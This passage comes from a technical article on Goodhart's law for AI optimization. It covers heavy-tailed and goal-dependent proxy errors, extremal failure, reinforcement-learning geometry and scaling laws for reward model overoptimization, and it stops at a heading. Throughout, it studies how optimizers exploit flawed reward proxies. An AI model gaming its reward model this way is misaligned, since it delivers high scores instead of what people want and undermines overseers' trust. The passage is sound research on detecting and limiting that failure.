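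With independent normal variables, the correlation does go to zero, but extremely slowly. With a goal between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, it becomes negative, so the highest scorers in the shortlist are on average worse than the lowest. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a large value does so by an average margin proportional to that value. Suppose the error's density falls as 1/x⁴ and the threshold is 10. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and if it passes, its proxy averages 14.5. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if it passes, its proxy averages 15. The correlation can drop as low as −1/2, and by the time it returns to zero, the average goal has fallen back to its unselected value.

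El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from such cases that if the overall correlation between proxy and goal is ρ and the error may have a thick tail, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is nearly half of all options for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The threshold is too strict as a general rule. In one of their calculations, where the goal also followed a power law, the harm began only at about the top one in four million.

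They also report that with log-normal error the goal seemed to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, though they doubt that the numerical computation is reliable. The theorem on catastrophic Goodhart covers this case and implies that any gain from a second rise must eventually disappear too.

A correlation near zero does not by itself show that selection has stopped working. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore look at the average goal too, and distinguish four outcomes:

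| Outcome | What happens as the threshold on U rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | U and V stay positively correlated among the top scorers, and average V approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but average V still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Average V stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Average V approaches its minimum |

The "maximum" may be infinite. Independent normal variables were classed as a very weak case in 2024 and are now classed as benign. Catastrophic Goodhart counts as weak because the goal settles at its ordinary average rather than its minimum, even if the correlation turns negative before then.

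### The independence assumption

All the reassuring results so far assume that the error is independent of the goal. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls this implausible, doubting that the extremal failures people usually worry about with proxies would resemble independent noise. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy humans, but not in a world with far more inanimate copies of humans than real ones. Similarly, an expert's opinion of a research plan normally reflects its quality, but not if the plan contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

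The post acknowledges that the independence assumption fails in practice. More ambitious plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to judge, so both V and X vary more among them. The post also acknowledges that training a model is different from selecting among its outputs. The argument for assuming independence as a first approximation is that some features of a plan, such as an optimistic tone, may raise its rating without affecting its quality much.

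Kwa and colleagues show that the assumption matters with a counterexample in which the error is unbiased and light-tailed for every value of V. V is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. This proxy is strictly more accurate than one with an independent error of variance 4, because it measures very good and very bad options perfectly.

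For a large t, an option can reach U ≥ t either by being excellent, with V ≥ t and no error, or by being mediocre with an error of about t. The probability of the first shrinks like exp(−t²/2) and that of the second only like exp(−(t − 1)²/8), so as t grows, mediocre options soon outnumber excellent ones among those that pass. At t = 4, nearly 2% of all options are mediocre ones that pass by luck, while only about 0.003% have V ≥ 4. The average V among options that pass can therefore no longer grow without limit.

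Kwa and colleagues state that it goes to 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. Among the mediocre options, the density of V after selection is proportional to exp(−v²/2) · P(X ≥ t − v). For large t the second factor grows roughly like e^(tv/4) as v rises, so the selected options crowd toward the upper end of the interval, at v = 1. The average goal at several thresholds is:

| Threshold on U | Average V, independent error of variance 4 | Average V, error only for V between −1 and 1 |
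|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.96 |

The corrected limit does not change the main conclusion. Removing the error from the best options replaced unlimited growth with a ceiling of 1, and raising the threshold from 1 to 4 eliminated more than half of the gain. Under independence, the best options stayed ahead partly because they had favorable errors as often as the other options did.

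A similar dependence arises when a language model answers questions that are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and incorrect answers μ₀ and σ₀. The highest of many scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the mean matters most at first, but the standard deviation decides the contest for large n. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls to zero. The highest incorrect score catches up at about

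n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)).

With a difference of 1 between the means and σ₁ = 1, n* is about 3,000 if σ₀ = 1.25 but only 7 if σ₀ = 1.5. Every score in this model has a light tail, so light tails alone do not ensure that harder selection keeps helping. The formula gives only the order of magnitude of the best n, but Yano and colleagues use it to decide when to stop sampling, after estimating the two distributions from unlabeled scores. They report that scores from real reward models fit the predicted patterns.

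### Can dependent noise do lasting harm?

If errors can depend on the goal V, selection can leave the optimizer worse off than before. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves constructing such a case as an exercise. In one solution, positive and negative values of V are equally likely, with exponential tails on both sides. Good options (V > 0) have no error. A bad option with V = v < 0 has an error of v² − v or its negative, with equal chances, so its error averages zero, but its proxy is v² when the error is positive. To reach a proxy of 100, a good option needs V ≥ 100, whereas a bad one needs only V ≤ −10 and a positive error. The options that reach this threshold are therefore almost all bad, and they get worse as the threshold rises.

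In that example the size of the error grows quickly as options get worse, which an evaluator might notice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the goal can fall to minus infinity even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal. In their construction, only the thickness of the error's tail changes, and the worst options have the thickest tails. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options would not reveal this problem.

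Majka and El-Mhamdi ask which kinds of dependence are harmless. Let V and X be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and let a > b. Then for a high threshold m,

E[V | U > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this ratio is the reliability k = a/(a + b). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the ratio is 0.67 without covariance, 0.6 when c = 0.5, and 1 when c = −0.5. A positive covariance lowers the goal's share because the error supplies more of a high score. A negative covariance means good options tend to be underrated, so one that still scores highly must be very good. In all these cases the goal grows without limit, and Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence between the goal and the error does not change this benign outcome when both are normal.

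That conclusion depends on the condition a > b. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the ratio is −0.25, so the goal falls on average by a quarter of a unit for each extra unit of proxy. But the covariance of U and V, a + c, is also negative here, so selecting for a higher proxy lowers the expected goal from the start. Jointly normal variables cannot produce a proxy that works in ordinary cases and reverses at the extremes, because the relation between them is linear throughout.

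Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which a lighter tail does more harm. The goal V is exponential with mean 1, and the error X tends to be larger when V is smaller. Over all options, P(X > x) = (η/x)^(β − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger β means a lighter tail. The average goal among options selected at threshold m, E[V | U > m], is about (η/m)^(β − 1), so it falls toward zero, the minimum of V, as m rises. At m = 10η, this average is about 0.01 for β = 3 and 0.0001 for β = 5.

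This result depends on how one measures optimization pressure. The fraction of options that pass the threshold is also about (η/m)^(β − 1), so a lighter tail makes the same threshold far more selective. If the fraction selected is fixed instead, the weight of the tail hardly matters. For example, keeping the top 1% gives an average goal of about 0.01 for any value of β. The harm comes from the link between large errors and small V.

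### The tails of real reward models

Whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors is partly an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions in quantile plots and applied the Hill estimator, which should stabilize if the tail follows a power law.

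The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than normal and one outlier. Since random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The gains were small, and Llama would write the best sequence with a probability of only about 10⁻⁵⁸². More recently, *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) took 5,000 scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial answers to a competition problem, and similarly found that the upper tail closely followed a truncated normal distribution.

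These measurements make very heavy tails unlikely in the range that the samples cover. They are less informative about larger searches, since 16,000 samples provide little evidence about events with a probability of one in a million. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, adds that Kwa and colleagues fitted no parametric model of the tail and did not test whether their estimates were stable. In a pilot for Zhou's own study of toxicity scores, which used 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier, but the difference almost vanished with 30,000 prompts. Scores expressed as probabilities also seemed to have heavy tails, but the tails looked light once Zhou converted the scores to log-odds.

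The studies measured the proxy U, because nobody can observe the error X without knowing the goal V. Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed U as a strong sign of light-tailed error, since two heavy tails would have to cancel for the inference to fail. However, the tail of U depends on the scale of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their order. Replacing each high score with its logarithm can make a heavy tail light without changing which option wins, so a light-tailed proxy can select just as badly as the original. The transformation makes the error, which was independent heavy-tailed noise, depend on V.

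Evidence also suggests that the errors of some reward models are not independent, light-tailed noise. If they were, the goal would keep rising under harder optimization, but earlier experiments at OpenAI found that it can fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the goal, perhaps because outputs with very high errors have features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

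## How does extremal Goodhart arise far from the observed cases?

Extremal Goodhart can occur even without random error. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways. In model insufficiency, the fitted relation is too simple, so it is nearly right for the observed cases but badly wrong beyond them. In a change of regime, the fitted relation is correct for the observed cases, but a different relation applies past some boundary.

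### A straight line fitted to a curve

When sugar was scarce, an early human who found a snack cake would have been right to eat it. But the taste for sugar has no upper limit, so people can keep wanting more after it stops benefiting them.

Suppose that s units of sugar a day have a benefit of V = s − 0.05s², and that ancestral diets contained between 0 and 2 units. The best straight line through that range is about U = 0.9s + 0.03. Within the range its error never exceeds 0.034, and its correlation with the true benefit is above 0.999. Beyond the range it fails badly:

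| Sugar (s) | Proxy U | Goal V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| 30 | 27.0 | −15.0 | 42.0 |

The s² term causes all of this, but between 0 and 2 it is too small to notice. If each observation of the benefit had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimated curvature would reach twice its standard error only after about 700 observations. Manheim and Garrabrant give the same explanation for machine-learning models that underfit, for example by using a low-degree polynomial because the higher-degree terms hardly matter in the data. People may also deliberately choose a simple measure because it is easier to use.

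A rule that kept sugar below 2 units would prevent the failure but give up most of the available benefit, which peaks at 10 units.

### When a different relation takes over

If the regime changes outside the observed cases, even a perfect fit to those cases does not help. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the error X takes one form when the proxy is at or below some value a and another form above it. Sometimes the measurement causes the change. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so an insurer who predicts storm damage from its readings will underestimate damage from the strongest winds. The change can also be in the world itself. Wind speed varies with height in one way within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, and in another way above it. Someone who learned the relation near the ground and used it to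 look for the windiest altitude would soon be applying it where it does not hold.

Someone who kept collecting observations below the boundary would eventually detect the curve in the sugar example but would learn nothing about the wind above the boundary layer.

In Garrabrant's example, the effect arises without a curve or a faulty instrument, because only points inside a circle are possible. Let U and V be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and remove every point at a distance of 5 or more from the center. Without the circle, the average V at a given U would be 0.8U, which is 3.2 at U = 4 and 3.92 at U = 4.9. Inside it, V must stay below √(25 − U²), which is 3 at U = 4 and about 1 at U = 4.9.

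| Proxy U | Average V without the circle | Highest V the circle allows | Average V inside the circle | Cases with a proxy at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 in 800 |
| 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1 in 130 million |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | fewer than 1 in a trillion |

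Best-of-n works as expected until n reaches roughly ten thousand. After that, the winner's V declines toward zero, but only slowly as n grows, because extreme cases are so rare in a normal distribution. An optimizer that could construct a case with U = 4.9 directly, instead of sampling until one appeared, would lose the gain at once.

### Why optimizers end up in such regions

The circle removes only about one in 5,000 of the normal distribution's points, and the correlation still rounds to 0.80. Someone who measured the correlation in a sample of a thousand cases would have no reason to suspect a boundary.

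Correlation is an average over all cases, weighted by how common they are, whereas an optimizer selects the single case with the highest proxy value. Suppose the proxy U and the goal V have a correlation of 0.8 across a million cases, and one case is replaced with one where U = 10 and V = −10. The correlation falls only from 0.8000 to 0.7998, but choosing the case with the highest U now selects the replacement. This case is rare but within the data, so avoiding unfamiliar cases would not necessarily exclude it. Garrabrant gives another reason to expect the relationship between U and V to fail when U is very large, which is that patterns tend to break along simple boundaries, and "all cases where U is very large" is a simple category.

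In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model a proxy and a goal that each assign every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder brings the goal down to its lowest possible value, whatever method the optimizer uses. They prove that if no state has a goal value of 1, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic.

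Their example is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings. Sending both trains straight on is worth 0.9, diverting one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which one, and diverting both is worth 0 because it causes a crash. The proxy gives the first three settings the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could be wrong about only one of them and still lead a strong optimizer to a crash. Perfect states, those with a goal value of 1, provide some protection. If there are P of them, a proxy must be wrong about at least P + 1 states to cause a catastrophe, because it has to undervalue all the perfect states as well as overvalue a bad one.

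Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the limit on disagreement. One can always add a spike to the proxy at the worst state and make it so thin that random testing would almost never hit it. The proof doesn't estimate how often training would produce such a proxy, and a learned proxy with a single thin spike at the worst possible state seems unlikely. But the result shows that a low rate of disagreement on random cases cannot by itself guarantee that the best-scoring case is a good one.

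### Unfamiliar options can be better or worse

Suppose an AI system learns surgery from records of operations in which surgeons cut out tumors with scalpels. Each operation has a score, which is higher when fewer cancer cells remain. The system could imitate the best surgeons, use a laser that removes the tumor more thoroughly, or dissolve the patient in acid. The acid gets the best score because it leaves no cancer cells.

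The laser and the acid are both unlike anything in the records, so a rule of staying with familiar operations would exclude them. To tell them apart, the system could check what else went with a high score in the records. Patients with successful operations usually survived for years, thanked the surgeon and paid more tax over their lives. All of this would still be true after laser surgery, but none of it would be after the acid.

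This check is a looser version of staying close to the data, because it compares the results of an operation instead of the method. Its drawback is that the recorded results of successful operations may include some that nobody wants. Successful patients may have complained more about pain, because patients who learned that their operation had failed had more serious concerns. Successful patients may also have developed dementia more often, because they lived longer. A system that tried to preserve the whole pattern would deliberately cause some pain and do nothing to prevent dementia. People would have to tell it which parts of the pattern they don't want.

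### Goods that compete for a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), an early formal account of extremal failure, explains where a boundary like Garrabrant's circle might come from. It describes a world with L attributes that people value. The goal V rises with each attribute, while the proxy U rises with some and does not depend on the others. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

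They first prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level there. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The optimizer could lower it slightly without affecting U and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. U would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

Their main example is a website that recommends content. It has four attributes, namely advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers use only these two in the proxy. If no attribute can fall below zero and the site begins with high diversity and well-being, optimization could proceed like this:

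| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy U | Goal V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, revenue and engagement are low and easy to raise, so the site gains a lot of both for a small loss of diversity and well-being. At 5 each, the gains and losses are equal. After that, the site loses more than it gains, but the proxy keeps rising.

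Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which V eventually falls below any given level. First, the set of feasible states that reach that level must be bounded and contain its boundary, so pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, the result does not depend on the optimization method or on which attributes the designers chose.

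Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak to show that optimization does harm in a given case, because a lower limit on the missing attribute may prevent it. In Neth's example, the goal is V = x + y, the proxy is x, neither x nor y can be negative, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so V ≈ 4.25. Someone who started at (3, 3), where V was 6, is worse off, but someone who started at (2, 2), where V was 4, is slightly better off. The conditions are too strong because they exclude any goal that has a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies fail for such goals too.

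Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state in which this attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. Since optimization drives missing attributes to their minimum, it must then end in a worse state than today's. This argument is clearer, but the premise now contains most of the conclusion. Whether a university department that maximizes its number of publications ends up worse off depends on whether any number of insignificant papers could make up for the loss of significance, which cannot be derived from the model.

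The model's assumption about resources is also questionable. It lets the optimizer trade the attributes against each other freely within its budget, but many of the things people value rise and fall together, and separating them may take an extremely capable optimizer. For example, a website might find it hard to keep users engaged for years while making them miserable. This leaves some room for error in the proxy, but less as optimizers become more capable. If AI systems learn their proxies from people, the proxies may improve too, and the outcome then depends on whether they improve faster than the optimizers do.

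Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The optimizer could keep every attribute the proxy omits at its present level, so that a proxy that matches V at those levels rises only when V does. Or people could keep replacing the proxy as circumstances change, so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. Combining the two leads to the best possible state in their model. Neth objects that the combined remedy requires people to measure every attribute and how much each contributes to V, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

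Cross and colleagues have since extended the model to proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. For example, a restaurant's AI system might optimize for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but weigh them differently than the owners do. The system will choose a state in which neither can increase without the other decreasing. In the worst case, it chooses whichever of these states the owners like least, such as one with a great many meals and no satisfaction, so a proxy can lead to a bad outcome even if it includes everything the owners value.

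### The geometry of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why optimizing a flawed reward often helps at first and then does harm.

We can describe a policy, or way of behaving, by listing how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Both the proxy reward and the true reward are linear on this shape, so each has a fixed direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between these directions measures how much the two rewards diverge.

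Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the proxy is U = x + y and the goal is V = y, so the angle between their directions is 45 degrees. The possible policies satisfy x + 2y ≤ 6, and neither x nor y can be negative. Starting from (0, 0), the optimizer moves diagonally, the direction that raises U fastest, and V rises too. At (2, 2) it reaches the boundary x + 2y = 6, with U = 4 and V = 2. It can still raise U by moving along the boundary toward larger x and smaller y. It stops at the corner (6, 0), where U = 6 and V = 0.

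The proxy and the goal are both linear, so their directions stay the same along the path. The reversal comes entirely from the wall, much as it came from the circle in Garrabrant's example. Not every wall causes a reversal, but each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so a reversal becomes more likely as optimization continues. A smaller angle between the proxy and the goal makes a reversal less likely.

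Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the effect is in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. This figure depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often carefully designed proxies fail, but it does show that the effect can occur without a specially constructed example.

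### Stopping early

The same geometry suggests when to stop. Suppose the designers do not know the true reward but are sure that its direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step cannot lower any such reward if the proxy's rise per unit of distance moved is at least sin θ times its steepest possible rate. The optimizer should stop when the rate falls below this threshold.

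In the two-dimensional example, the steepest rate is √2, or about 1.41, and sin 45° is about 0.71, so the threshold is their product, 1. U rises at a rate of 1.41 along the diagonal but only 0.45 along the wall. Because 0.45 is below the threshold, the optimizer stops at (2, 2), where V is highest on its path.

The rule depends on the assumed angle. If the designers believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be only 0.25, so the optimizer would continue along the wall and V would fall to zero. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed angle is too small, the rule may do no better than unlimited optimization. They suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned, or from expensive expert judgments of the true reward.

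Stopping early can also sacrifice reward when the angle is correct. If the goal were V = x instead of V = y, its angle to the proxy would still be 45 degrees, but V would rise from 2 to 6 along the wall. The rule uses only the angle, so it stops at (2, 2) in both cases. In the experiments, it prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for settings where avoiding a fall is essential. In large environments, the exact calculation is infeasible, so designers would have to approximate it.

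Neth discusses a less formal version, in which people optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. This does not require an angle, but people must be able to tell whether V is rising or falling. They may be unable to if the damage appears only after a delay, or if something unrelated to the optimizer, such as a natural disaster, causes the decline. If the optimizer is an AI system, it must also allow people to switch it off.

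### How to tell the two effects apart

If errors are independent and normally distributed, the average value of the goal, V, never falls as the proxy rises. If harder selection lowers V, the cause may be extremal failure, but may also be an error that is heavy-tailed or depends on the goal, as in the cases Kwa and colleagues studied. The fall in V that researchers at OpenAI found with reward models is therefore not enough to establish which of these caused it.

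Independent errors cannot bring V below the average it has without selection, so they cannot explain a fall below that level, such as the one at 30 units of sugar.

Another test is to measure the winner again, which will probably expose a lucky trial or a clerical mistake. But measuring Robert Wadlow again would give the same 2.72 m, because his height was measured correctly. Better measurement therefore reduces the error in the trials but doesn't improve a prediction of Wadlow's basketball ability from his height. A stable result does not prove extremal failure, however, because a seven-footer's height is also stable, and the difference between his predicted and actual ability is ordinary regressional error.

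To tell regressional error (the seven-footer) from extremal error (Wadlow), one can fit a line to the average V at each value of U among ordinary cases, extend it, and compare a few extreme cases with it. The line already allows for regressional error, so seven-footers should be about as good on average as it predicts, whereas Wadlow was far worse. In the circle example, the line predicts a V of 3.6 at U = 4.5, but the actual average is 2.0. If extreme cases fall well below the line and repeated measurements confirm their proxy values, the relation has probably changed. One exception is a stable but irrelevant feature with a heavy tail, such as a flattering style that is extreme in a few answers and raises their scores whatever their quality. It would give the same results in both tests, but the selected answers should then be of roughly average quality, not worse.

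The comparison requires finding the true V of extreme cases, which may be expensive or, if an option is dangerous, unacceptable. Testing only moderately high cases is a poor substitute. In the circle example, the average V still matches the line almost exactly at U = 3, which only one case in 800 exceeds, so testing up to that point would not reveal the decline that begins at 3.7.

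## What do experiments with learned reward models show about each effect?

Language models are convenient for studying both effects because a researcher can sample thousands of answers to the same prompt, score them all, and increase the optimization pressure in small steps. Most of these experiments use a reward model as the proxy.

### Reward models and KL divergence

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer. The model gives every answer a score U. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

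P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U₁ − U₂))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

Developers can then pick answers by best-of-n, or use reinforcement learning to train the language model itself to write high-scoring answers. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, contrasts overoptimization with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. When a model is overoptimized, it does get higher scores, but those scores no longer track what people want.

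Both methods move the answers away from the base distribution, and researchers usually measure how far with the KL divergence. If Q is the base distribution and P the optimized one,

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence is the average log of the probability ratio, taken over outcomes drawn from P, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model begins 10% of its answers with an apology before training and 50% afterwards, and nothing else about the answers changes. The KL divergence is then 0.5 · log 5 + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51.

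For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Rank all the answers the base model might give by proxy score, from q = 0 for the lowest to q = 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this ranking, while the best of n draws has density nqⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the log of this density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Shifting a normal distribution by m standard deviations takes a KL divergence of m²/2, so an average score can rise roughly in proportion to √KL. The formulas below write this square root as d.

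### A large model in place of people

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring V directly would have meant paying people to judge a vast number of answers, so they replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that had been trained on human preferences in earlier work. V is the score from this "gold" model.

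The proxies were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. To train them, the researchers had a language model write pairs of answers and marked the answer that the gold model scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for validation. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores, setting the average score before optimization to zero.

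One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it ranked a description of a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves. As the number of answers grows, the average proxy score U keeps rising, while the average gold score V rises to a peak and then falls.

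### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to V for each method:

- Best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method, so a value from one law doesn't correspond directly to a value in the other.

For best-of-n, the slope of V is α − 2βd, so V peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the highest score.) V returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

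For reinforcement learning, the slope of V is α − β log d − β, so V peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, V peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, or a KL divergence of 7.4. The slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that this law holds for very light optimization, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes an n of about 1,400:

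| n | KL divergence | d | Goal V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

V declines slowly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Someone who stopped at n = 1,000 would not have seen V decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results they later collected up to n = 60,000. This makes the formula more credible than a curve fitted after the fact. They had less success predicting the proxy scores, which rose roughly linearly with d, but not closely enough for a straight line to extrapolate well.

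### What moves the peak

Larger proxies tolerated more optimization. As their parameter count grew, β fell smoothly under both methods, and for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons clearly improved the result, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

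The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from it. But V peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between U and V was almost the same.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization pressure under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted V against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

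Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing KL divergence in the reward, as developers often do. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not V. It only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, so it affected V much as stopping early would. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings, and there are also theoretical reasons why such a penalty can fail.

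### Later tests of the laws

Some newer methods have no separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, developers train the language model directly to give more probability to the preferred answer in each pair. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters this way to summarize posts, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty on this divergence was weak, quality often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

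The law for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law. The evidence for the hump is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact formula.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average V over 128 new prompts. This peak V rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

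That is very slow growth, since a 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxies, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A formula with log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Formulas with √M or M fitted much worse. The pattern persisted when the researchers randomly reversed a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from a simple model in which V is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the model assumes the comparisons reveal nothing about other answers. The best of 2M answers exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2M). Limiting the KL divergence to K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). The smaller bound applies, so developers should let K grow roughly with log M, since a larger K goes beyond what the data can support.

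This model explains why V stops rising but not why it falls. Its proxy is each answer's expected value given the comparisons, and maximizing a correct expected value more strongly cannot lower V on average. For average V to fall, a real reward model must be less well calibrated than this proxy.

### Do α and β separate the two effects?

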